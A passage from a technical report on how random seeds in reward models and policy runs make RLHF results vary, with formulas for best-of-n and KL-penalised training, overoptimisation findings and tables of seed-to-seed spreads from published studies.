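With v = 4, the variance of the gap would be 8 if ρ were 0 and 0.8 if ρ were 0.9. It would be zero if the layers differed only by constants.

The way an output layer learns would shift the scores of both responses in a pair by some shared amount. The layer's score is a weighted sum of features, and training changes a weight only to the extent that its feature differs between the two responses. A feature that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, has almost no effect on the loss, so its weight stays near its random starting value and moves both scores equally.

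How often the ten layers would rank the two responses differently also depends on the average gap. Suppose the gap is normally distributed across layers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the average gap is 1 point, about 25% of layers would score the wrong response higher. If it is 5 points, fewer than 0.1% would. Variance also rises when one layer spreads all its scores more widely, even if its rankings are unchanged. Top-pick agreement, the measure used for the T5 models, does not have this problem.

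This experiment could understate or overstate the effect of a full fine-tuning seed. Freezing the shared network removes any disagreement that would come from learning different features, which would make the effect look smaller. But the output layers also had little chance to move away from their random starting weights, which could make it look larger. With a peak learning rate of 0.00001 that fell gradually over 2,060 steps, the optimiser could move a weight by about 0.01 in total, and common defaults for a layer of this width give starting weights of around 0.01 to 0.02. Longer training might have brought the ten layers closer together, because when a single output layer is fitted on fixed features, different starting points lead to the same best fit wherever the data determine one.

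### Model sizes and seeds these studies leave unmeasured

None of the three studies trained a reward model larger than 3 billion parameters with more than one seed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger one, T5-XXL, once per task and used it as a judge. Banerjee and colleagues also used a larger judge, a public reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The studies provide no estimate of how much either judge would change with a new seed.

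Only the T5 experiment varied the pretraining seed. T5 has separate networks for reading the input and writing the output, while Gemma, Llama and most other current language models use a single network for both. These studies therefore don't measure how the pretraining seed affects single-network models. The Gemma experiment measures only part of the fine-tuning seed's effect, because it left out the order of the data and the training of the rest of the network.

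The three studies also did not vary the seed of supervised fine-tuning, which often comes between pretraining and reward modelling. That seed may have little effect because fine-tuning is short, but the reward model starts with whatever features the fine-tuned model has.

Some of these gaps would take less computation to fill than others. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so other groups can study the effects of both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at sizes up to 3 billion parameters without pretraining their own models. To study the fine-tuning seed at a larger size, a group could download a current 8-billion-parameter base model, fine-tune it five times on the same comparisons with different seeds, and count how often the copies choose different responses. Measuring the effect of the pretraining seed at that size would require several complete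 pretraining runs.

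## How optimisation turns reward disagreement into different policies

The comparisons of reward models so far used responses from language models that had not yet been optimised against a reward model. Optimisation shifts a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model's seed partly determines which responses it overrates, so different seeds lead to different policies.

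### Picking the best of n responses

Write the score that reward model i gives a response as

r_i = t + s + u_i,

where t is the response's true quality, s is an error that every seed shares, and u_i is an error specific to seed i. Suppose that, across the responses to a prompt, these parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances T, S and U. The scores then have variance T + S + U.

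The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages c_n, which is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Each part of the score contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. A reward model with another seed shares t and s, but its own error averages zero on a response that it did not pick. The chosen response therefore has these average scores:

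- under the reward model that picked it: c_n · √(T + S + U)
- under a reward model with another seed: c_n · (T + S) / √(T + S + U)
- in true quality: c_n · T / √(T + S + U)

With n = 16, T = 1 and S = U = 0.5, the improvement is about 2.50 when measured by the reward model being optimised, 1.87 by one trained with a different seed, and 1.25 in true reward. Half of the apparent improvement is real, a quarter comes from the shared error and a quarter from the seed.

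The share of the improvement that also appears under another seed's model is (T + S) / (T + S + U), which is also the correlation between the two models' scores. This share stays the same as n increases, but the gap in points widens because it grows with c_n. The best-of-n results from Eisenstein and colleagues test both predictions. The table shows how far the chosen summary beat a randomly sampled one with their 3-billion-parameter reward models for TL;DR.

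| Responses per prompt | Under the model that picked it | Under models with the same pretraining | Under models with other pretraining | Share confirmed by other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 76% |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 76% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 76% |

The share stays at 76% while the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.53 points. This share is close to the correlation of 0.77 implied by how often these models choose the same response from a pair. For models with the same pretraining, the share is 89% to 90%, and the implied correlation is 0.90. On HELPFULNESS, the share for models with different pretraining stays between 81% and 84%.

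The normal distribution predicts the size of the improvement less accurately. It predicts that the improvement, as measured by the reward model that picks the response, will grow 4.2-fold from n = 2 to n = 64, but the actual increase was 3.5-fold. Very high scores were rarer than in a normal distribution.

### When different picks change the average score

When two seeds produce reward errors of the same size, their policies select different responses, but in this model those responses have the same average quality, 1.25 in the example. If the errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, they largely cancel over a big test set. The seed can change a policy's average score only if the errors differ in size between seeds or push in the same direction on many prompts.

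A preference for length is an error of the second kind. Suppose reward model A scores responses as t + 0.5ℓ and reward model B as t − 0.5ℓ, where t is true quality and ℓ is length, which is unrelated to quality and scaled to have variance 1. The two models are equally accurate. When each is used to select the best of n = 16 responses, the selected responses have the same average true quality, 1.58.

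Suppose the evaluator is a third model that gives longer answers higher scores, using t + 0.5ℓ. Its average score for the picks is c_n times the covariance between its scores and the reward model's, divided by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. That gives 1.97 for A's picks and 1.18 for B's. A lab that happened to use A for its new method and B for its baseline would report a clear win for the method, even though the whole difference came from the choice of reward model.

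### Training with a KL penalty

For reinforcement learning, the divergence follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Setting the derivative of the KL-penalised objective to zero for each response, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, gives

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x),

where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing this by the same formula for reward model j removes π_ref:

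log[π_i(y|x) / π_j(y|x)] = [r_i(x, y) − r_j(x, y)]/β + constant.

The log-ratio between the two policies is the difference between their reward models' scores divided by β, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. A smaller β, which means a weaker KL penalty, therefore makes the policies differ more.

Suppose reward model i scores response P half a point further above response Q than reward model j does. The odds of P over Q are then exp(0.5/β) times as high under the optimal policy for i as under the optimal policy for j. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.5, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. Eisenstein and colleagues, who write λ for β, used values from 0.01 to 0.5 on TL;DR.

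As β approaches zero, each policy puts all its probability on its top-scoring response, so a tiny change in two nearly tied scores can change which response the policy gives. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) develops a theory of such discontinuities and argues that optimising a misspecified reward can make a policy jump to a qualitatively different style of behaviour.

If scores are normally distributed as before, the average gain is (T + S + U)/β under the policy's own reward model, (T + S)/β under another seed's, and T/β in true quality. These have the same proportions as in best-of-n. The distances are also simple:

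- KL divergence of each policy from the starting model: (T + S + U)/(2β²)
- KL divergence between the two policies: U/β²

With the earlier variances and β = 0.5, the gains are 4, 3 and 2 points. Each policy has a KL divergence of 4 nats from the starting model and 2 nats from the other policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Halving β doubles the gains and quadruples both divergences.

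These formulas describe the optimum, but real training may stop well before it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far policies diverge early in training, for a simplified policy that learns from exact gradients with no KL penalty. If two reward functions differ only on responses that are improbable at the start, the policies trained on them stay close for a while. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the initial probability of those responses must be exponentially smaller. In practice, a reward model also scores only the responses that the policy samples, so disagreement about improbable responses matters little until the policy starts to produce them.

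### Disagreement between trained policies

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked how well reward models agreed while PPO trained a policy on TL;DR. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per validation prompt and calculated the Spearman correlation between the reward models' rankings of them. The average correlation fell during training, particularly at low β, and was substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining than between those that shared it.

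The normal model does not predict this fall, because weighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its average but leaves its variances and correlations unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the fall to distribution shift, since the preference data provide little information about the kind of text the policy has learned to write. Alternatively, a trained policy's five summaries may be more alike, so their true differences are smaller and errors of the same size reorder them more easily. The rank correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

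Their HELPFULNESS experiment shows more directly that policies can learn different habits. They trained a policy with each of five 770-million-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs. Three of the five policies came to format about 50% of their replies as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. PPO's randomness may explain part of the difference between the policies, because each came from a separate run. On TL;DR, by contrast, summaries became much longer with every reward model, which is what an error shared by all seeds would produce.

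A cleaner design keeps the policy seed fixed and changes only the reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) did this in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, with 20 output layers on a shared Llama-3.2-1B network. They used one layer at a time as the reward model for PPO, with several targets for the KL divergence. They then scored each policy on 128 held-out prompts with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward.

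| Policy, and KL limit at which they measured it | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B: no better than before training | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: no better than before training | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |

Some policies therefore improved while others got worse, even though they used the same policy seed. Failures became more common as the policies moved further from the starting model. Fixing the seed does not remove all sampling noise, because the policies soon diverge.

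Better reward models would probably fail less often, since these averaged only 58.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The shared network also limits how much the 20 layers can differ. The percentages are best treated as approximate, because the paper reports 68 Pythia results at the smallest limit, and 15.5% of 68 is 10.5, which is not a whole number of policies.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton established how optimising a reward model can backfire. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised against those. They could then compare the score being optimised with the gold score.

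As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declines as the divergence grows further. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants.

The normal model explains the rise but not the decline. Its true gain, T/β, equals √(2·KL) · T/√(T + S + U), so it grows with the square root of the KL divergence. For the true gain to decline, errors must grow relative to true quality as the policy moves away from familiar text.

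In Gao and colleagues' setup, a KL penalty controlled how far the policy moved. At a given KL divergence, it raised the training reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same pattern with real preference data. They trained TL;DR policies with individual reward models of three sizes and used the larger T5-XXL reward model as the judge. The table shows the average score the judge gave at each KL penalty strength.

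| Size of the driving reward model | β = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.97 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 770 million | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 3 billion | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score by 1.33 points with the smallest reward models and raised it by 0.14 with the largest. If seeds also differ in where the decline begins, the same β could leave one run still improving and another past its peak. The table cannot show whether they do, because each figure is an average over reward models.

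### Equally accurate reward models can teach at different speeds

Reward models can also produce different policies without disagreeing about which responses are better. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods also respond to the distances between them. In a simple policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, the push on response y is

π(y) · [r(y) − average r],

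before any KL penalty. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response that the policy is likely to produce, all these pushes are close to zero and the policy hardly learns.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. It also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true reward arbitrarily slowly, while a model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can raise it quickly by scoring one very good response far above all the others.

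They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on data with different shares of responses from the policy itself, and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the models' scores were on the same overall scale. Three of the five trained models had almost the same accuracy on the standard UltraFeedback responses.

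| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 50% | 25% | 0% | Compressed ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 | 0.111 |

Razin and colleagues trained with each reward model three times. The compressed model raised true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models did better than ArmoRM itself, whose reward variance was only 0.256. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, so the winner of a comparison can depend on when training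 stops.

These reward models differed in their training data as well as their seeds, so the experiment does not show how much reward variance changes from seed to seed. A difference in scale alone would change the optimal policy. Multiplying every score by 1.2 has the same effect on that policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by 1.2, so a seed that spreads its scores 20% more widely weakens the KL penalty by about 17%. Putting reward models on a common scale prevents this, as does GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

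Reward model errors can also speed up learning. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can concentrate probability on a common but mediocre response, which stalls progress towards a better one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. Two seeds can therefore produce reward models with the same number of errors but lead to policies of different quality. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

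### Nearly equal policies in RewardBench 2

The main evidence against large differences comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can find the correct response among several. The paper also trains the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models, using PPO at β = 0.05. It compares the resulting policies by their average score on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

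Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, were trained on prompts like those used for PPO, and did reasonably well on the benchmark. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored 59.8, and the worst produced one that scored 60.2. Only much weaker reward models produced clearly worse policies. Three that scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark produced policies that scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

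Each reward model was apparently used for a single PPO run, since the paper reports 17 experiments for 17 reward models and gives no error bars for the policies. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs. The paper also reports the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which raises the scores and can bring them closer together.

Two pairs of reward models in the results have identical listed settings and presumably differ by seed. The policies trained with one pair scored 59.5 and 60.3, and those trained with the other scored 54.5 and 55.8. The first pair's gap of 0.8 points is two thirds of the full range across the nine good reward models, so the data cannot show whether the differences among the nine reflect quality or chance. That range, 1.2 points, is small compared with the improvement of about 6 points from training, but it could easily hide or reverse a half-point difference between methods.

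Policies with similar average scores can still behave differently. Several of the tasks test mathematics, code or factual recall, where a policy can change the length, tone or formatting of its responses without changing its answers. The log-ratio formula predicts how much the probabilities of particular responses will differ between policies, but not how much average task scores will differ.

Stronger optimisation also did not always increase the differences in task scores. When Malik and colleagues used the same nine reward models for best-of-16 selection, scores ranged from 48.0 to 53.8, a spread almost five times as wide as after PPO. Best-of-n applies the reward model to the test questions themselves, so its mistakes there directly lower the score. PPO uses the reward model on other prompts, so it affects the test answers only through what the policy learns.

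The ranking of reward models can reverse between best-of-16 and PPO. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest best-of-16 scores of all 17, from 54.7 to 56.4. With PPO, they produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 56.4, well below those trained with the nine Tulu-based reward models. Llama Instruct and Tulu share the same pretrained base model, so differences in post-training were enough to make these reward models work poorly for training the Tulu policy.

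## How much scores vary between repeated policy runs

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, two pairs of policies with identical listed settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points. The policies in each pair probably had different reward models as well as different policy runs, so the gaps cannot show which mattered more. Experiments that keep the reward fixed isolate the effect of the policy run, and most of them use verifiable rewards.

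### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let Y be the score a lab reports after it trains a reward model M, trains a policy in a run P, and tests that policy on a fixed set of questions. The law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | M]) + E[Var(E[Y | M, P] | M)] + E[Var(Y | M, P)].

Write the three terms as σ²_M, σ²_P and σ²_E. A different experiment estimates each one:

- σ²_M, the reward-model draw, is the variance between reward models in the average score of the policies they produce. A lab estimates it by training several reward models and several policies with each.
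- σ²_P, the policy run, is the variance between policies that share a reward model. A lab estimates it by training several policies on one reward model.
- σ²_E, evaluation sampling, is the variance between repeated tests of one finished policy. A lab estimates it by running the same test again with new sampled answers.

Scores from the training experiments also include evaluation noise. If a lab trains several policies on one reward model and averages k tests of each, the variance between the policies' scores is σ²_P + σ²_E/k, so the lab has to subtract σ²_E/k to estimate the policy-run variance σ²_P. If it trains R policies on each of several reward models, the variance between the reward models' averages is σ²_M + σ²_P/R + σ²_E/(kR), and it has to subtract the last two terms to estimate the reward-model variance σ²_M.

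The total variance is the sum of the variances from the three sources. Suppose their standard deviations are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points, where the 0.3 comes from evaluation. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.70, so the standard deviation of the whole pipeline's scores across seeds is 0.84 points. Removing all evaluation noise would reduce it only to 0.78.

### Measured spreads

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) reports three GRPO runs on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same maths problems. The runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six benchmarks. On AIME24, a competition set of 30 problems, they scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6%.

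Several other groups have repeated runs of GRPO or a close variant. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) both did so at two model sizes, and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives three runs on AIME problems. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) repeated DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on questions about images. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained agents that look up information with five seeds per method, and *DAGent* (2026) used three seeds for the same kind of agent. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, trained a small model to click the right spot on a screenshot.

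The closest match to RLHF is an image-editing study, *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026). It trained one reward model on human preferences and used it in three reinforcement learning runs that differed only by seed.

Two sources report much larger spreads. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated supervised fine-tuning five times and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a spread of about five points between seeds in the book's own reinforcement learning runs.

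The table gives standard deviations (SD) or ranges in percentage points, except for the figures from Yang and colleagues, which use the benchmarks' own scales. The standard deviations for Shan and colleagues and the AIME runs were calculated from the published scores.

| Source and score | What changed between runs | Runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues: GRPO, average of 6 maths benchmarks | Policy seed | 3 | SD 0.4, range 0.7 |
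| Shan and colleagues: same runs, AIME24 only | Policy seed | 3 | SD 1.2, range 2.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*: GRPO, average of 6 maths benchmarks | Policy seed | 3 per size | SD 0.5 (1.5B), 0.4 (7B) |
| *QLPO*: GRPO, average of 5 benchmarks | Policy seed | 3 per size | SD 0.7 (3B), 0.5 (7B) |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*: DAPO, average of 14 benchmarks | Data order and response sampling | 3 | SD 0.3 |
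| Ma and colleagues: search agents, average of 7 benchmarks | Training seed | 5 per method | SD 0.7 to 0.8 |
| *DAGent*: research agents, each of 3 benchmarks | Data order and initial adapter weights | 3 | SD below 1.6 |
| Li Chen and colleagues: clicking accuracy on 3 test sets | Optimiser, data and sampling seeds | 3 | Ranges 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*: GRPO, AIME, one attempt | Policy seed | 3 | SD 0.6 |
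| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*: same runs, best of 256 attempts | Policy seed | 3 | SD 2.3 |
| Yang and colleagues: gain on 2 image-editing benchmarks | Policy seed, same reward model | 3 | SD 0.06 on a gain of 0.95, 0.04 on 0.48 |
| Fraser and colleagues: harmfulness score, most extreme case | Fine-tuning seed, no reinforcement learning | 5 | 73% to 82% |
| Verma: reinforcement learning runs on a small budget | Whole run | Not stated | SD about 5 |

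The standard deviations of benchmark averages are similar across studies. Five of these studies give 15 standard deviations for an average over at least five benchmarks, including arms that the table leaves out, and all 15 are between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

Each figure is imprecise on its own. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times an estimate from three runs, so the agreement between studies is stronger evidence than any single row. But most of these numbers come from appendices meant to show that a new method is robust, and a group whose scores varied widely between runs would have less reason to report the variation.

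### Why the figures differ so much

Averaging over benchmarks explains part of the gap between rows. In the GRPO runs of Shan and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.2 points on individual benchmarks and 0.4 points on their average. The latter is close to the 0.34 points expected if scores on each benchmark varied independently, so most of the random variation cancelled out.

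Averaging across benchmarks cancelled less of the variation in the search agents that Ma and colleagues trained with their own method. The standard deviation between runs averaged 1.3 points on single benchmarks. If the variation had been independent across benchmarks, the standard deviation of the seven-benchmark average would have been 0.54, but it was 0.8. A run that did well on one benchmark apparently tended to do well on others.

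Small test sets also widen the spread. Retraining changes which individual questions a policy gets right, and in a long test these changes tend to cancel. If a policy answers each of m questions once, is right on a share p of them, and its luck is independent from question to question, the standard deviation between runs is at most

√(p(1 − p)/m).

For the same search agents, this ceiling is 4.4 points on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. The measured spread was 2.6 points, so luck on individual questions could explain all of it. On 2Wiki, which has 12,576 questions, the ceiling is 0.4 points and the measured spread was 1.5. The spread exceeded the ceiling on all six of the larger benchmarks, so some runs really were better or worse across many questions, and a longer test would not remove that difference.

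On AIME24, the differences in score between runs may come entirely from sampling the answers. Shan and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in each of three runs, and 127, 116 and 118 of the 480 answers were correct. Sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.0 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.2. The gap of more than two points between the highest and lowest scores is therefore weak evidence that the runs produced policies of different quality.

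But a small test set doesn't always produce a large spread. Li Chen and colleagues' three runs differed by only 0.4 points, or two questions, on the 510 questions of OSWorld-G. All three started from the same checkpoint, and clicking on a screenshot leaves less room for variation than writing a long solution.

The ranking of repeated runs can depend on the metric. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the GRPO runs solved 7.6% to 8.7% of AIME problems on a single attempt, and 43.3% to 47.8% when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. The run with the lowest single-attempt score had the highest score with 256 attempts.

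Response length varies more than accuracy. In *QLPO*, GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model had a mean accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while mean response length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12% of the mean. Variation in length matters more in RLHF than in mathematics because judges and reward models often favour long answers.

Longer training gives small early differences between runs more time to grow, but it can also bring runs back together if they all approach the same ceiling. Li Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps and saw some of the smallest differences in the table, while Ma and colleagues trained for 200 steps and saw larger ones. These studies don't show which effect is stronger, because the two groups also used different tasks, models and starting points.

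A few failed runs can account for most of the variance in scores. If a share q of runs collapse and score D points lower, they add q(1 − q)D² to the variance. Suppose healthy runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and one run in ten collapses and loses 15 points. The overall standard deviation is then 4.6 points. A researcher who trains only three runs has a 73% chance of seeing no collapse, and would then probably underestimate the variance by a wide margin.

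Collapse may be one reason for Verma's five-point figure. The book describes several kinds of collapse, including search agents whose sampling lost nearly all its variety early in training. But it doesn't tie the figure to a task, test set or number of runs, so small test sets could be the cause instead. With 100 questions, luck on individual questions alone can produce a standard deviation of up to five points. Verma also found that one setup with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the ordinary 16-bit version. A seed spread measured on one arm may therefore be wrong for another arm in the same lab.

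The harmfulness result overstates the typical spread. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on an ordinary instruction dataset, and after four passes through the data the score was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. They chose this as the most extreme case among four combinations of model and dataset, each tested after every pass. Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap. With 440 prompts, it could add a standard deviation of up to two points, which would typically give five runs a range of less than five points. The fine-tuning data also contained nothing about safety, so training did nothing to keep refusals steady, and they could drift with the seed in a way that a rewarded skill would not.

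### Evaluation error is separate from training variance

Many papers compute a confidence interval for a score by resampling the test questions. This interval estimates how much the trained policy's score might vary on other questions of the same kind. It uses results from only one training run, so it doesn't measure how much the score could change if the policy were retrained.

In the earlier example, Lab 1's single run of method A scored 62.0%, although the method averages 60.5%. If the lab tested that policy on a million questions, its 95% interval would be about ±0.1 points. The interval would be correct for that policy but would exclude the method's true average. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't change how far the policy is from that average.

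The interval from resampling the questions can be much wider or much narrower than the variation from training, so neither can be used to estimate the other. For the OSWorld-G score of Li Chen and colleagues, the interval is about ±4.3 points, ten times the range between their training seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training variation was about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error.

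Repeating the test with new evaluation seeds has the same limitation. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) tested one trained image generator with three evaluation seeds and got scores of 23.00, 22.99 and 22.98 from PickScore, a reward model for images. The paper calls its results consistent across seeds and says repeated training runs were too expensive. A reader who sees only "three seeds" could mistake this for a measurement of training variance.

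Removing evaluation noise is the cleanest way to separate it from variation in training. Li Chen and colleagues always took the model's most likely output, then tested one checkpoint three times on different GPUs. Each time, it got 278 of 510 questions right on OSWorld-G and 852 of 1,530 on a second benchmark. All the variation between their training seeds must therefore come from training.

When answers are sampled, repeated tests give an estimate of each share. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this with small agents in a grid world, comparing a network that has memory with one that doesn't. Testing each run three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point gap from 43 to 36. That number is roughly proportional to the variance, so if f is the share due to evaluation noise,

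1 − f + f/3 ≈ 36/43, which gives f ≈ 0.24.

About three quarters of the variance came from training, so retesting could not have removed it. The share could be quite different in language models.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) states that its intervals resample only the problems. It then adds the variance between two control runs with different seeds and concludes that it cannot reliably detect effects smaller than about 3 points. Two runs give only a very rough estimate of the variance between seeds, but using that estimate is better than assuming the variance is zero.

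Changes in the evaluation setup can cause larger errors than either kind of sampling. Yang and colleagues measured the untrained image editor at 6.42 on a benchmark where an earlier paper had reported 6.28. This 0.14 gap is more than twice the standard deviation between their training runs. Verma reports a worse case, in which two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, which Verma has not been able to reconcile.

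### How much of the variance comes from the reward model

No published RLHF study appears to have trained several reward models from different seeds and then several policies with each, so nobody has measured σ²_M and σ²_P in the same pipeline. Compute is an obvious obstacle, since five reward models with five policies each would require 25 policy runs, or 800 GPU-days if each run used as much compute as those in RewardBench 2.

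Changing one seed at a time is cheaper but doesn't give the shares. Ignoring evaluation noise, write the score with reward model i and policy seed j as

Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where a_i is the effect of the reward model, b_j the effect of the policy seed, and c_ij whatever is peculiar to the combination. Changing only the reward model gives a variance of σ²_a + σ²_c, and changing only the policy seed gives σ²_b + σ²_c. Adding the two counts σ²_c twice.

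In RLHF, σ²_c is probably large, because the same policy seed soon has different effects under different reward models. Banerjee and colleagues used 20 different reward models with one policy seed, so their experiment overstates the reward model's own contribution, σ²_a, by an unknown amount.

The nearest thing to a full measurement comes from outside RLHF. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote reward functions as computer code, and small agents trained on them. The paper first changed one seed at a time, with ten reward functions and ten training seeds, and in several environments the two shares added up to more than 100%. It then combined every reward function with every training seed in four environments and estimated the reward function's variance as

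(MS_reward − MS_error)/R,

where R is the number of training seeds, MS_reward is R times the variance between the reward functions' average scores, and MS_error is the variance that neither factor explains alone. Reward functions appeared to be the main source of variance in one environment, a puzzle with a key and a locked door. Separately written programs can reward quite different things, however, so they probably vary more than reward models that differ only by seed.

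For RLHF itself, the RewardBench 2 pairs give a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Half the squared gap between two runs estimates the variance of one run. The gaps of 0.8 and 1.3 points give 0.32 and 0.85, which average 0.58, so the standard deviation is about 0.76 points. If the two runs in each pair do differ in both seeds, this figure includes the combined variation from the reward model, the policy run and the evaluation.

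In the runs with a fixed reward, benchmark averages had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points, or variances of 0.09 to 0.64. Subtracting these from the total variance of 0.58 shows that the reward model could account for anywhere from none to about five sixths of it. The total is also uncertain because it is based on two pairs, and the fixed-reward figures mostly come from GRPO with verifiable rewards instead of PPO with a learned reward model.

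Retraining the reward model adds variance σ²_M, which cannot be negative. The average spread between policies that share a reward model is therefore a lower bound on the spread for the same pipeline when the reward model is retrained too. A lab that repeats only its policy runs will tend to underestimate how much a full reproduction could differ from its result.

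## How a single-run comparison mistakes noise for a method effect

A lab compares two methods by subtracting one noisy score from another. The amount of noise left in the difference depends on what the two runs share, and in RLHF the most important thing they can share is the reward model.

### The five parts of a score

Write the score of a run that uses method m and reward model i as

Y = μ_m + a_i + g_mi + p + e.

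- μ_m is the method's average score over all the seeds the lab might have drawn. The method effect is μ_A − μ_B.
- a_i, the reward-model draw, is how far reward model i raises or lowers the scores of both methods alike.
- g_mi, the interaction, is how much better or worse reward model i suits method m in particular.
- p is the noise of the policy run.
- e is the evaluation error.

The last four parts have mean zero and variances σ²_a, σ²_g, σ²_P and σ²_E. A lab that studies only one method can't separate a_i from g_mi and can estimate only their combined variance, σ²_M = σ²_a + σ²_g.

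Even the scale of a reward model's scores can affect one method more than another. A wider spread of scores weakens the KL penalty under PPO but usually not under GRPO, so comparing the two on one reward model can favor or disadvantage PPO in a way that another reward model would not.

### What sharing a reward model cancels

A lab comparing two methods can train a separate reward model for each, use one reward model for both, or train K reward models and run both methods on each. The table shows what each source of noise adds to the variance of the measured difference between the methods, with R policy runs per method on each reward model.

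| Source | Separate reward models | One shared reward model | K shared reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model draw | 2σ²_a | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2σ²_g | 2σ²_g | 2σ²_g/K |
| Policy runs | 2σ²_P/R | 2σ²_P/R | 2σ²_P/(KR) |
| Evaluation | 2σ²_E/R | 2σ²_E/R | 2σ²_E/(KR) |

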